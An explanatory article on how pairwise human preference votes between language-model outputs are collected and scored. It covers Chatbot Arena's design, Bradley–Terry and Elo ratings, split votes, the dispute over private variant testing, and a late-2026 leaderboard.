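# Pairwise human preference voting on language model outputs, and how to read split votes

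## What is a preference vote between model outputs?

A pairwise vote is one person's choice between two texts (outputs) that language models wrote in response to the same request (the prompt). Researchers collect these votes to learn which of two models people prefer, and the companies that build the models also use them for training.

Suppose a tenant asks for a short message to get a deposit back from a landlord who is keeping it because of a scuffed wall. Two outputs appear side by side, with nothing to show which models wrote them. The left one has four friendly sentences and an offer to talk on the phone. The right one is twice as long, with a paragraph on why scuffs count as ordinary wear and a deadline of fourteen days. The tenant clicks on the firmer one. The record now contains the prompt, both outputs and the choice, but not the reason for the choice or whether the tenant found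 it easy. A second tenant, on better terms with the landlord, could well have clicked on the friendly message, and it would be odd to say that either of them had made a mistake.

### Why evaluators ask for votes

People don't need to vote on questions with known answers, because a program can mark a multiple-choice test or check a sum cheaply and with the same result every time. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say that most tests of language models are of this kind. Their examples include MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They object that such tests leave out open-ended requests, and that fixed questions can leak into a model's training text, so a good score may partly reflect memory. They add that for many complex tasks a definitive answer is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish.

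That last difficulty is the main reason for voting. No answer key exists for the message to the landlord, advice on whether to change jobs, or an explanation of inflation for a twelve-year-old. One can check such texts for false statements, but two texts that contain none can still differ greatly in how useful they are to a reader, and the obvious way to find out is to ask readers.

People use marks out of ten differently, and one person's seven is another's nine, so marks are hard to compare even though they seem to hold more information than a choice. Chiang and colleagues chose comparison for this reason. They saw little hope of getting a large crowd of strangers to apply the same grading rules, whereas anyone can say which of two texts they like better. However, a comparison shows only which output the voter preferred, not by how much. A tenant who would never send the friendly message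 and a tenant who hesitated for a minute contribute one vote each. A win also doesn't show that the winning output was good, because the voter may have picked the less bad of two poor ones. Some voting sites offer extra buttons for that situation.

### One vote, one prompt, many prompts

People who quote preference results tend to confuse three quantities. The smallest is the single vote, which records what one person preferred on one occasion.

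An output's vote share is the fraction of voters who chose it over the other output for the same prompt. If ten people read the two messages to the landlord and six choose the firm one, that message has a vote share of 60%. The prompt has a clear winner if nearly all ten choose the same message, and a split vote if they divide five to five or close to it.

A model's win rate is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins over many prompts. It describes the model, but it also depends on the opponent and the mix of prompts. In data from Chiang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 68% over 2,564 comparisons with an earlier version of GPT-4, and 90% over 144 comparisons with Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the opponent, which is one reason public rankings fit a score to each model using all the comparisons together.

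A win rate is an average of vote shares across prompts, and very different sets of vote shares can have the same average. A 60% win rate for model A therefore doesn't show that six in ten people prefer A on a typical prompt. Suppose ten voters each compare models A and B on the same ten prompts, for 100 votes in total. The table shows two ways A could get exactly half of them.

| | Votes for A and B on each of prompts 1–5 | Votes for A and B on each of prompts 6–10 | Total for A | Win rate of A |
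|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters divide on every prompt | 5–5 | 5–5 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Voters agree on every prompt | 10–0 | 0–10 | 50 of 100 | 50% |

The last column alone makes A and B look about equally good, which leaves out most of what matters when the voters agree on every prompt. In that case, all ten voters prefer A's output on prompts 1–5 and B's on prompts 6–10, so a company could give everyone the output they prefer by sending the first five prompts to A and the rest to B. When the voters divide on every prompt, five of the ten would prefer the other output whichever model answers. To do better, the company would have to know something about the person asking.

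A little algebra makes the difference exact. Write $s_i$ for A's vote share on prompt $i$, and $m$ for the number of prompts. If every prompt has the same number of voters, the win rate $W$ is the plain average of the vote shares, and the following identity holds:

$$W(1-W) \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} s_i(1-s_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}(s_i-W)^2$$

The left side is the variance of a single vote, which measures how unpredictable the vote is to someone who knows only the win rate. The first sum on the right measures how much voters disagree with one another about the same prompt, and the second measures how much the prompts differ. At a win rate of 50%, the left side is 0.25. All of this comes from disagreement between voters if they split evenly on every prompt, and from differences between prompts if they are unanimous on every prompt. Real data will usually fall in between. For example, five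 prompts that go 8–2 and five that go 2–8 also produce a win rate of 50%, with 0.16 coming from disagreement between voters and 0.09 from differences between prompts.

This matters because evaluators often can't look up the vote shares. On the site that Chiang and colleagues describe, visitors write their own prompts, so each comparison normally has its own prompt and only one voter. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 and a model called Mistral Medium were compared there 566 times, with a win rate of 0.50. Those votes are equally compatible with 566 prompts on which any crowd would have divided evenly, and with 283 prompts on which everyone would have preferred GPT-4 plus 283 on which everyone would have preferred Mistral Medium. Sorting the prompts by kind (code, poems, medical questions) can partly distinguish these cases if one model wins most of the code prompts and loses most of the poems.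 Distinguishing them further requires several people to vote on the same two outputs.

### From Thurstone to Chatbot Arena

The method is much older than language models. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published "A Law of Comparative Judgment", a theory for measuring things that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of a crime. Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of an item varies somewhat around a typical value each time they consider it. If two items' typical values are far apart, nearly every comparison favours the same item. The closer the values are, the more the impressions overlap and the more evenly the judgments split. One can therefore use the proportion of judgments favouring one item to estimate how far apart the two items are on a scale.

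In the theory's simplest form, which assumes the same amount of scatter for every pair, an even split can only mean that the two items have about the same value. This reading calls for caution, because the two tenants would split the vote on the landlord's message even though each would see a considerable difference between the outputs.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare items two at a time. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had arrived at the same formula in 1929 for chess tournaments. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score and calculates the probability that one item beats another from the difference between their scores. Arena, the largest public voting site for language models, still computes its rankings this way, according to its *FAQ*.

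Comparisons became central to language models through training. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in early 2022, paid contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was an efficient way to collect them. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output of a pair a contractor would rank higher, and adjusted the language model so that its outputs earned high predicted scores. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The result made the commercial value of preference data clear. Training this way also meant that developers were now optimising for what a preference vote measures.

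Chatbot Arena moved the comparison from the laboratory to a public website. It began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and started collecting votes in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt, reads the outputs of two anonymous models and votes. The site then reveals the models' names. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. The conversations covered over 100 languages, though 77% were in English.

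### The practice in late 2026

The site became a company called LMArena in 2025 and has called itself Arena since January 2026. It reported a little over 3 million votes in April 2025. In January 2026, LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026) reported 50 million votes since May 2025. In June 2026, co-founder and chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos put the total at more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month, in *$100M in eight months*.

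Each ranking uses far fewer votes than the total. On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) used 9,241,799 votes to rank 427 models. Much of the difference presumably comes from the separate votes on images, video, search and web development. The total may also include votes on models that visitors picked by name, which never count towards the public rankings.

LMArena makes money by selling evaluations. When the project became a company, LMArena wrote that it had not fully worked out a business model, but that AI companies wanted neutral and reliable evaluation. In September 2025 it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that LMArena says shows model developers and other businesses how models perform in practice, based on feedback from the site's users. By June 2026, Angelopoulos reported revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard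 everyone uses*, adds that this was more than triple the December level, and that customers pay for what they use, so the income does not recur as a subscription would. Reuters reported a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026, and in October Arena announced a further $200 million of funding at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

The developers whose models Arena ranks are thus also among its customers, and they use the votes well before a model is public. Arena lets them enter unreleased models under codenames. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site as "summit", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image appeared there as "nano-banana". A developer can test several variants and see which one voters prefer before deciding what to release. Arena also passes some user feedback to developers, according to its *How It Works*. In June 2025 LMArena said that votes had already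 changed how laboratories train their models and which ones they release. The company has an interest in saying so, but the codenamed tests and the sums that customers pay make the claim believable.

In September 2025 the data-labelling company Scale AI launched a rival to Arena called SEAL Showdown, which ranks models using votes from people in more than 100 countries. It reports results separately by region, profession and age group (Bloomberg, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

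Arena has begun to publish measures other than the human vote. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) lists two from July 2026. One is a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account alongside preference, and the other is AutoEvals, which rate a new model before enough people have voted on it. AutoEvals use reward models built from millions of Arena users' votes. OpenAI also used a reward model to train InstructGPT.

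## How are the votes collected?

Visitors to Arena type their own prompts into an empty text box. Chiang and colleagues offered no ready-made prompts because they wanted the variety of requests that people bring. The two models' outputs appear side by side as A and B. The visitor can vote for either output, declare a tie, or reject both by clicking "both are bad". Anyone who can't decide yet can keep chatting with both models and vote later. The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes. Because a model's output can also reveal its identity, a keyword filter removes conversations that mention a model or its maker.

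Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the conversation can continue after a vote, with two newly drawn models answering the next prompt. Both models receive the winning output as part of the conversation so far. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each model receives the output from its own side. In a release of 140,000 votes, LMArena (2025) found that about 70% were the first vote in their conversation. From the second vote on, Google's Gemini models won less often and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate fell much less when the inherited output also came from a Gemini model, so later votes seem to depend partly on how well a model continues another model's text.

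Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Votes from these battles have counted towards the rankings since May 12, 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The requests tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Visitors can skip these battles, and Arena discards the skips.

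### Drawing the models, recognising the voters

A site with hundreds of models can't compare all pairs equally often, and it would waste votes if it tried. Chiang and colleagues proposed drawing each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about it. For a pair $a$ with $n_a$ votes so far and an estimated variance $\hat\Sigma_a$, the probability of a draw is

$$P(a)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_a}{n_a+1}}$$

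If two pairs have the same variance, this rule draws a pair with 100 votes about thirty times as often as one with 1,000. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, estimating head-to-head win rates to the same precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random drawing. The reduction was much smaller for the models' overall scores, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

Arena also considers visitors' experience when choosing models for battles. An earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* gave the ten highest-scoring models a sampling weight of 3. Under the current rules, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have an equal chance of being selected, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles include only public models.

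Arena weights each vote in inverse proportion to the probability of drawing that pair, so that pairs shown often don't dominate the scores. If the site shows one pair four times as often as another, each vote on the first pair counts a quarter as much as a vote on the second. This removes the bias, but the result for the rarely shown pair is still less certain because it has fewer votes.

Arena knows little about who is voting. People can vote without logging in, although account holders get higher usage limits, and Arena invites everyone to vote as often as they like. Chiang and colleagues told voters apart by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. They also devised a test for suspicious voters, which compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same two models and adds up how surprising the voter's choices are. They tried it on 50 users, 25 of whom they had picked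 out by hand for suspicious behaviour such as typing "hi" a hundred times. A strict setting flagged 14 users, including 13 of the 25 suspicious ones. A looser setting flagged 21 of the suspicious users but also 8 of the 25 normal ones.

In September 2025 Arena began removing the votes of people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. If that filter resembles the published test, it could also remove the votes of people with unusual but consistent tastes. They repeatedly vote against the majority, as do people who click without reading, and such a test can't easily tell the two groups apart.

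### One prompt, one vote

Arena has collected millions of votes, but hardly ever two on the same comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a set of 128,287 Arena comparisons, comes with a warning that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models.

Some prompts repeat. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that about a quarter of each day's prompts closely resembled one from an earlier day. Many were greetings or favourite test questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". People also often put the same prompt to a new pair of models right after voting. But the same pair of models rarely gets the same prompt twice, because the site draws new models each time and even 100 models make 4,950 possible pairs. If a pair did get the same prompt again, both models would usually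 word their outputs differently, because they choose words partly at random.

An output's vote share on a single Arena prompt is therefore either 100% or 0%, apart from ties, regardless of how a larger group would have voted. Collecting more votes doesn't solve this, because ten million more votes would come with millions of new prompts.

An advantage of this design is that the one voter also wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted, while a second voter would have to guess. For its video rankings, Arena once let members of its Discord community vote on videos that others had requested, as well as their own. In March 2026 it limited video voting to the person who wrote the prompt.

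*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed two datasets in which several people judged each pair of outputs. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the outputs in each of 10,000 pairs and either declared a tie or marked one as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both outputs in each of 12,000 pairs separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The paper counted a difference of one point between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

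MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were originally published with only the annotators' merged answers. HelpSteer2 also left out the pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly, so models trained on it were trained without the clearest split votes. Zhang and colleagues released the individual answers and found that preferences diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, mostly for reasons other than annotators' mistakes.

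Ustalov's *LLMFAO* (2023) had more voters per pair and far fewer prompts. Ustalov took existing outputs from 58 models on 13 prompts and had five annotators judge each of 2,139 pairs, for a total of about 10,700 judgments from 124 people. For each model and prompt, Ustalov chose the three pairs whose texts differed by the most single-character edits, assuming that very different texts are easier to compare. Ustalov acknowledged that a poor model could therefore be compared only with other poor models. The data also may not reflect how often votes split in general, because ordinary pairs of outputs are more alike.

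### Voting in the middle of a conversation

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an app that collects votes during chats. Users talk to a model of their choice, and the app occasionally offers them a comparison. If they accept, it shows them outputs from their current model and a challenger, with both names hidden. They can choose the left output, the right output, "both good" or "both bad". The conversation then continues from the winning output, or from the current model's output if neither won.

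Arena's battles in direct chats now work similarly, except that Arena draws both models at random. In both designs, the earlier conversation can bias the vote. Arena found that a model had an advantage when it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, and it now corrects the scores for this. Scale AI likewise adds a term to its scoring model for the output from the user's current model.

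Scale AI knows more about its voters. It verifies them and allows one account each. At launch their median age was 31, and 89% had a college degree. Users with fewer than 20 comparisons accounted for 95% of the total, so no small group dominated. Scale AI also ranks only public models and promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the rankings, whereas Arena shares conversations with the developers whose unreleased models it tests. But each Showdown comparison belongs to one user's conversation, so its data can't show split votes either.

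| | Source of the prompts | Voters per pair of outputs | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena battle | The voter | 1 | A, B, tie, both are bad |
| SEAL Showdown | The voter, in an ongoing chat | 1 | Left, right, both good, both bad |
| MultiPref | Mostly earlier users' requests | 4 | A or B (slightly or significantly better), tie |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly earlier users' requests | 3–5 | A mark from 1 to 5 for each output |
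| LLMFAO | A fixed set of 13 | 5 | A, B, tie |

### How the design changes the count

The buttons available to voters can change the result even when their opinions are the same. Suppose that six of ten voters see no difference between two outputs, three prefer A and one prefers B. With a tie button, the result is 3–1 with six ties, so A gets 75% of the decisive votes. In a forced choice, if the six indifferent voters divide evenly, the result is 6–4 and A's share is 60%. Forced choice is unusual on sites for text, but the speech site TTS Arena uses it, with the rule "One choice, no skips" (*Voting*). A tie button keeps indifferent voters out of the count for A and B, although people also press it for other reasons.

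Users who skip a comparison leave no vote, so Arena gets only decisive votes from its direct-chat battles. If the people who skip are often those who see little difference between the outputs, the remaining votes make preferences look stronger than they are. Scale AI lets users skip only before they have seen either output, so they can't be skipping because the outputs are close.

The position of the outputs also affects the votes. In the direct-chat battles, Arena found a bias towards the model on the left. Suppose that one voter in ten clicks on the left output without reading, and that 80% of the others prefer A. A then gets 82% of the votes if it is always on the left and 72% if it is always on the right. If the order is drawn at random for each voter, A gets 77%. Random order treats the two outputs fairly, but the careless votes still pull the result towards an even split. Even if every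 careful reader preferred A, it would get 95%. The order has to vary between voters because, if everyone sees the same output on the left, ten careless clicks in a hundred turn a 50–50 split into 55–45. Arena now estimates the left-hand advantage as part of its scoring model and subtracts it.

Waiting time may also affect votes. Showdown's users tended to prefer the output that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they associate a wait with more thorough work, but says something else about the slower outputs could explain the pattern.

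When voters choose their own prompts, the evaluator gets fresh prompts that people cared enough to write, but can't control the mix. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that English fell from over 80% of Arena's prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. Such a shift can change a model's win rate even if the model hasn't changed. With fixed prompts, an evaluator can repeat a comparison with as many voters as the budget allows, but the prompts may end up in a model's training data.

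In all these designs, voters usually judge one output per model and prompt. If ten people prefer model A's message to the landlord, they have compared only that message with the other model's. Model A might write a much weaker one on its next attempt. To learn which model is better at this request, an evaluator needs several outputs from each model as well as several voters.

Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. These volunteers vote on answers to their own prompts, but they aren't required to check the answers. When the same team asked graduate students to judge Arena battles and verify the facts, each comparison took three to five minutes. Recruited annotators can be instructed to check facts in this way, but they usually judge answers to prompts that someone else wrote.

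### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues were mainly concerned with unequal treatment of developers on Arena. Several work at Cohere, which has models on the site, and they disclose this. They combined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They counted 27 unreleased Meta variants in anonymous testing in the weeks before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. If a developer releases only the best-scoring variant, the public never sees the other scores.

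Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because each score contains some luck. If the scores of $N$ variants scatter around the same average $\mu$ in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest one will on average be

$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\mu+c_N\,\sigma,\qquad c_{2}\approx 0.56,\quad c_{10}\approx 1.54,\quad c_{20}\approx 1.87,\quad c_{50}\approx 2.25$$

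Singh and colleagues give simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from twenty. These figures are inconsistent because the formula requires a $\sigma$ of about 65 points for the first and about 27 for the second. Arena replied that the spread behind the 100-point figure was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 5.

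So the disagreement is largely about $\sigma$. If the variants are nearly identical, the spread is mostly chance, and Arena is right that the gain is small and fades as new votes come in. If voters like some variants more than others, the spread can be much larger and the gain lasts, because the chosen variant really does win more often. Arena regards this as a benefit, since it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable as long as the variant on the leaderboard is the one people can use. In April 2025 it wasn't, because Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to voters. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made this clearer and that the site would also add the publicly downloadable version.

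Singh and colleagues also entered the same Cohere model twice under different labels. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. A developer who keeps the higher score still gains from this chance variation, but with two entries and margins of that size, the expected gain is only about 6 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a large distortion.

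Arena shows some developers' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all battles, while the highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%. Arena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever makes them. It also said that open models had a 40.9% share, and that its critics had put this at 8.8%. The difference between these two figures is mostly a matter of definition. Singh and colleagues estimate 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, which together come to 38.6%.

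Reweighting corrects the scores for uneven sampling, but developers can still train on the prompts they have seen. To test how much this helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, the version without any Arena data had a win rate of 23.5% against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the version with 70% Arena data reached 49.9%. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly. Arena objected that an LLM judge had decided these comparisons, with no human votes. The experiment makes an advantage plausible, but it doesn't measure how large that advantage would be among Arena's visitors.

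Arena also denied having an "unstated policy", noting that LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had published rules for testing unreleased models. But in the same reply it promised to say explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear.

Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena has since started keeping a public list of all models it has withdrawn from battles. Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena has marked its score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will publish.

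The critics' two main proposals were that Arena publish every private score and limit each developer to a few variants, for instance three at a time. Arena adopted neither, and it still reports the results of anonymous tests only to the developer, who may withdraw a model before the test is complete.

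## How are votes turned into scores and rankings?

The simplest ranking sorts models by raw win rate. That works if every model meets the same opponents equally often, but on Arena they don't. GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of the time against an earlier GPT-4 and 90% against Mistral 7B. Its average win rate would be 79% if its votes were split evenly between those two opponents, and 88% if nine in ten were against Mistral. Chiang and colleagues also concentrated votes on pairs of similar strength, where the uncertainty was greatest. Such a scheme pushes the win rates of both strong and weak models towards 50%.

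One remedy is to compare every model with the same opponent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such a fixed baseline for ranking more than two models. The win rates are then comparable, but every vote has to include the baseline, even though most people want to know how the good models compare with each other. If the baseline is weak, the good models all beat it nearly every time, and the votes hardly separate them. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by using all the votes and adjusting for the strength of each opponent.

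### Multiplying the odds

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model $m$ a score $\xi_m$. The probability that $m$ beats $m'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(m\text{ beats }m')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_m-\xi_{m'})}}$$

If two models have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. The formula is easier to use as odds, the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss, which equal $e^{\xi_m-\xi_{m'}}$. Adding score differences therefore multiplies the odds. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C 75% of the time. The odds for A against C are then 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, so the formula predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

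If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C exactly 90% of the time. This is a strong assumption. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a weaker one, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least 75% of the time. Real voters may satisfy neither condition. They may prefer A to B for its accuracy and B to C for its friendly tone, and these advantages may not add up when A is compared with C. The formula also doesn't account for how similar two models are, so it makes the same prediction for two near-copies as for two very different models with the same score gap.

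### Fitting the scores

To find the scores, one asks which values would have made the actual votes most probable. If $w_{mm'}$ is the number of times $m$ beat $m'$, and $p_{mm'}$ is the win probability from the formula above, the likelihood of all the votes is

$$L(\xi)=\prod_{m<m'}p_{mm'}^{\,w_{mm'}}\,(1-p_{mm'})^{\,w_{m'm}}$$

and a computer searches for the scores that maximise it. (Arena has counted a tie as half a win for each side.) At the maximum, each model's predicted number of wins equals the number it actually has. The prediction for a particular pair can still be well off.

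Suppose A beats B in 75 of 100 votes and B beats C in 75 of 100, but A beats C in only 60 of 100. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, so the fitted scores can only approximate them. The last column of the table shows the result if A and C are compared ten times as often and A still wins 60% of the votes.

| Pair | Actual votes | Fitted win rate, 100 votes per pair | Fitted win rate, 1,000 votes for A–C |
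|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 62% | 56% |
| B against C | 75% | 62% | 56% |
| A against C | 60% | 73% | 62% |

The voters' preferences are the same in both fits, yet the scores are much closer together in the second, merely because the site showed one pair more often. This is why Arena weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing its pair. Chiang and colleagues choose the scores that minimise

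$$\sum_{t}\frac{1}{P(A_t)}\;\ell\!\left(H_t,\,p_t\right)$$

where $A_t$ is the pair in vote $t$, $H_t$ is the outcome, $p_t$ is the predicted probability, and the loss $\ell$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the scores gave to what the voter actually did. With these weights, the fit in the last column returns to the 62% and 73% of the one before. If the Bradley–Terry model described voters perfectly, the weights would make no difference in the long run. They matter because it doesn't, and the weights determine which compromise the ranking reports. LMArena, in the ranking code it has released as Arena-Rank, has since added another reweighting step for models with few battles.

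Each score comes with a confidence interval. Chiang and colleagues considered two ways to compute it. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the existing votes, refits the scores and measures how much they vary. The "sandwich" method uses a formula that remains valid when the Bradley–Terry model isn't exactly right. They chose the sandwich method because its intervals were narrower in large samples. But the interval accounts only for chance in which votes were collected. With a million votes for each pair in the example above, the fit would still give A a 73% chance of beating C, with a tiny margin of error, even though 60% of the voters who compared them chose A.

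### The Elo scale

Arena shows its scores on a scale familiar from chess. The United States Chess Federation adopted the Elo rating system in 1960, and on its scale the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of 91%, and the 3-to-1 odds from the earlier example correspond to 191 points. A lead of 2 points predicts a win rate of 50.3%, 30 points predict 54.3%, and even 100 points predict only 64%. When two models are close, every 7 points of lead add about one percentage point to the predicted win rate. The level of the scale is arbitrary, since adding 100 points to every score leaves all the predictions the same.

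In chess, an Elo rating changes after every game:

$$R_A' = R_A + k\,(S-p)$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, $p$ is the win probability predicted from the ratings, and $k$ scales each rating change. A model gains more points for an upset than for an expected win.

Elo scores depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models start at 1500 with $k=32$, and each wins one vote. The first winner rises to 1516 and the other falls to 1484. When the other model then wins, it gains slightly more than 16 points because it had the lower rating, and it ends about 3 points ahead. Reversing the order of the votes would reverse the ranking. A joint Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes at once and gives the two models equal scores.

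Recent games deserve extra weight in chess because players improve and decline. A language model normally stays the same between releases, so a vote from March is as informative about it as one from June. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that an Elo score, which is updated one vote at a time, never settles on a final value, whereas a Bradley–Terry score, which is fitted to all the votes together, does if a true value exists. Elo adapts when the data change, which could be useful if a company alters a model without renaming it. Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*. Chiang and colleagues say they switched because the Bradley–Terry scores are better statistical estimates.

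### The top of the leaderboard in November 2026

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), lists this top ten for text from November 23 to 29, 2026. The last column shows the win rate that the formula predicts for the leader at each gap. Labels such as "High" refer to the model's reasoning setting.

| | Model | Score | Votes | Leader's predicted win rate |
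|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ±6 | 17,102 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ±6 | 18,959 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ±4 | 45,277 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ±3 | 84,109 | 53.4% |
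| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ±8 | 5,842 | 53.6% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ±5 | 22,920 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ±4 | 64,030 | 53.7% |

The model in 30th place, Claude Opus 4.8 (High), has 1482 points. If the formula is right, people comparing it with the leader would prefer its output 44% of the time. The gaps are larger on Arena's leaderboard for web development, where first place is 77 points ahead of tenth and has a predicted win rate of 61% against it.

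Like any win rate, these figures are averages over prompts, so a predicted 51% doesn't mean that voters divide evenly on a typical prompt.

Against opponents of similar strength, a model with $n$ votes has a 95% margin of error of roughly $680/\sqrt{n}$ points, so halving the margin takes four times as many votes. The formula gives 10 points for Carbon and a little over 2 for Claude Opus 4.6, close to the 10 and 3 in the table. Carbon leads with the fewest votes of the ten models. It had 4,262 votes in the previous week's *AI大模型周榜* and seven fewer a week later, so Arena had apparently stopped showing it and removed a few votes while cleaning the data.

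Arena has changed how it turns intervals into ranks. Chiang and colleagues gave each model its best plausible rank, which is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models could share first place. Arena now orders the models by score alone and adds a "rank spread", which runs from the best plausible rank to the worst. Judging by the ten models in the table, Carbon's spread runs from 1st to 4th, and Claude Fable 5.2's runs from 3rd to 10th or lower, depending on the models below it.

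Treating overlapping intervals as a tie is slightly too cautious. Argon leads Muse Wonder by 8 points and their intervals overlap, but the two scores are unlikely to be off by their full margins in opposite directions. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the difference is $\sqrt{5^2+6^2}\approx 7.8$ points, so the lead is just large enough to count as real. It still corresponds to a predicted win rate of only 51.2%, an advantage few users would notice.

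Differences of a point or two are not newsworthy. Claude Fable 5.2 was 7th and Claude Opus 4.6 was 8th in the week to November 22. They swapped places a week later because Fable 5.2 lost one point. In early September, according to IT之家, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 2 points for first place, so voters were expected to prefer it 50.3% of the time.

### Adding style to the equation

A model can gain points by writing longer and more heavily formatted outputs. In August 2024 the site introduced style control to estimate how much of a score comes from this. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

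$$P(\text{left wins})=\sigma\big(\xi_{\text{left}}-\xi_{\text{right}}+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The $z$ values describe how the two outputs differ in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The coefficients $\gamma$ measure how much each difference affects the vote, and are estimated together with the models' scores. For length, $z_1$ is the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths. A difference of 20 tokens (word pieces) therefore gives a value of 0.02 for outputs of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for outputs of 40 and 20 tokens.

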